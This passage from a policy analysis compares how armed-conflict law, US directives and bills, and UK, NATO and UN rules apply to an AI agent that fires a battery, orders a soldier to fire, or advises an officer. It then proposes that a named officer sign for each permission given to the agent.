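Most of these rules are about weapons, so their effect on an agent depends on what role, if any, a person plays between the agent and the launcher. At the air base, the agent might send its order directly to a battery, order a soldier to fire, or recommend a shot to an officer who decides.

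| Rule | Agent fires the battery | Agent orders a soldier to fire | Agent recommends and an officer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Binds the commander who gave the agent its authority | Binds that commander and the soldier | Binds the officer |
| Directive 3000.09 | Probably covers the agent and battery together | Unclear | Covers the weapon but not the advice |
| Coons–Reed bill (not law) | Covers them together, with exceptions | Unclear | Unclear |
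| House draft (not law) | Covers the agent | Covers the agent | Covers the agent |
| British policy and NATO principles | Cover the agent in general terms | Cover the agent in general terms | Cover the agent in general terms |
| UN drafts (not in force) | Probably cover them together | Doubtful | Do not cover it |

The rules are weakest when the agent orders a soldier to fire. Because the soldier operates the weapon, a lawyer could call it semi-autonomous, even though the soldier did not choose the target and may know nothing about it. The agent would hold engagement authority in practice, even though the paperwork listed a human operator.

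The soldier's position is also uncertain. Soldiers must obey lawful orders from people with authority over them and refuse clearly unlawful ones. Software holds no rank, so its order can bind a soldier only if a commander has adopted it. A soldier who doubts the order needs to know who that commander is and how to reach them.

A force could deal with this by naming an officer for every permission it gives an agent. The officer would sign for the permission's limits and for the conditions in which testers had cleared the agent. The permission would lapse at the end of a shift unless the next officer signed for it. The House draft's requirement to identify who authorises, supervises and terminates a use of force comes closest to this. It would be unfair to punish the officer for an error that careful testing had missed, but investigators would know whom to question first after a wrong strike.
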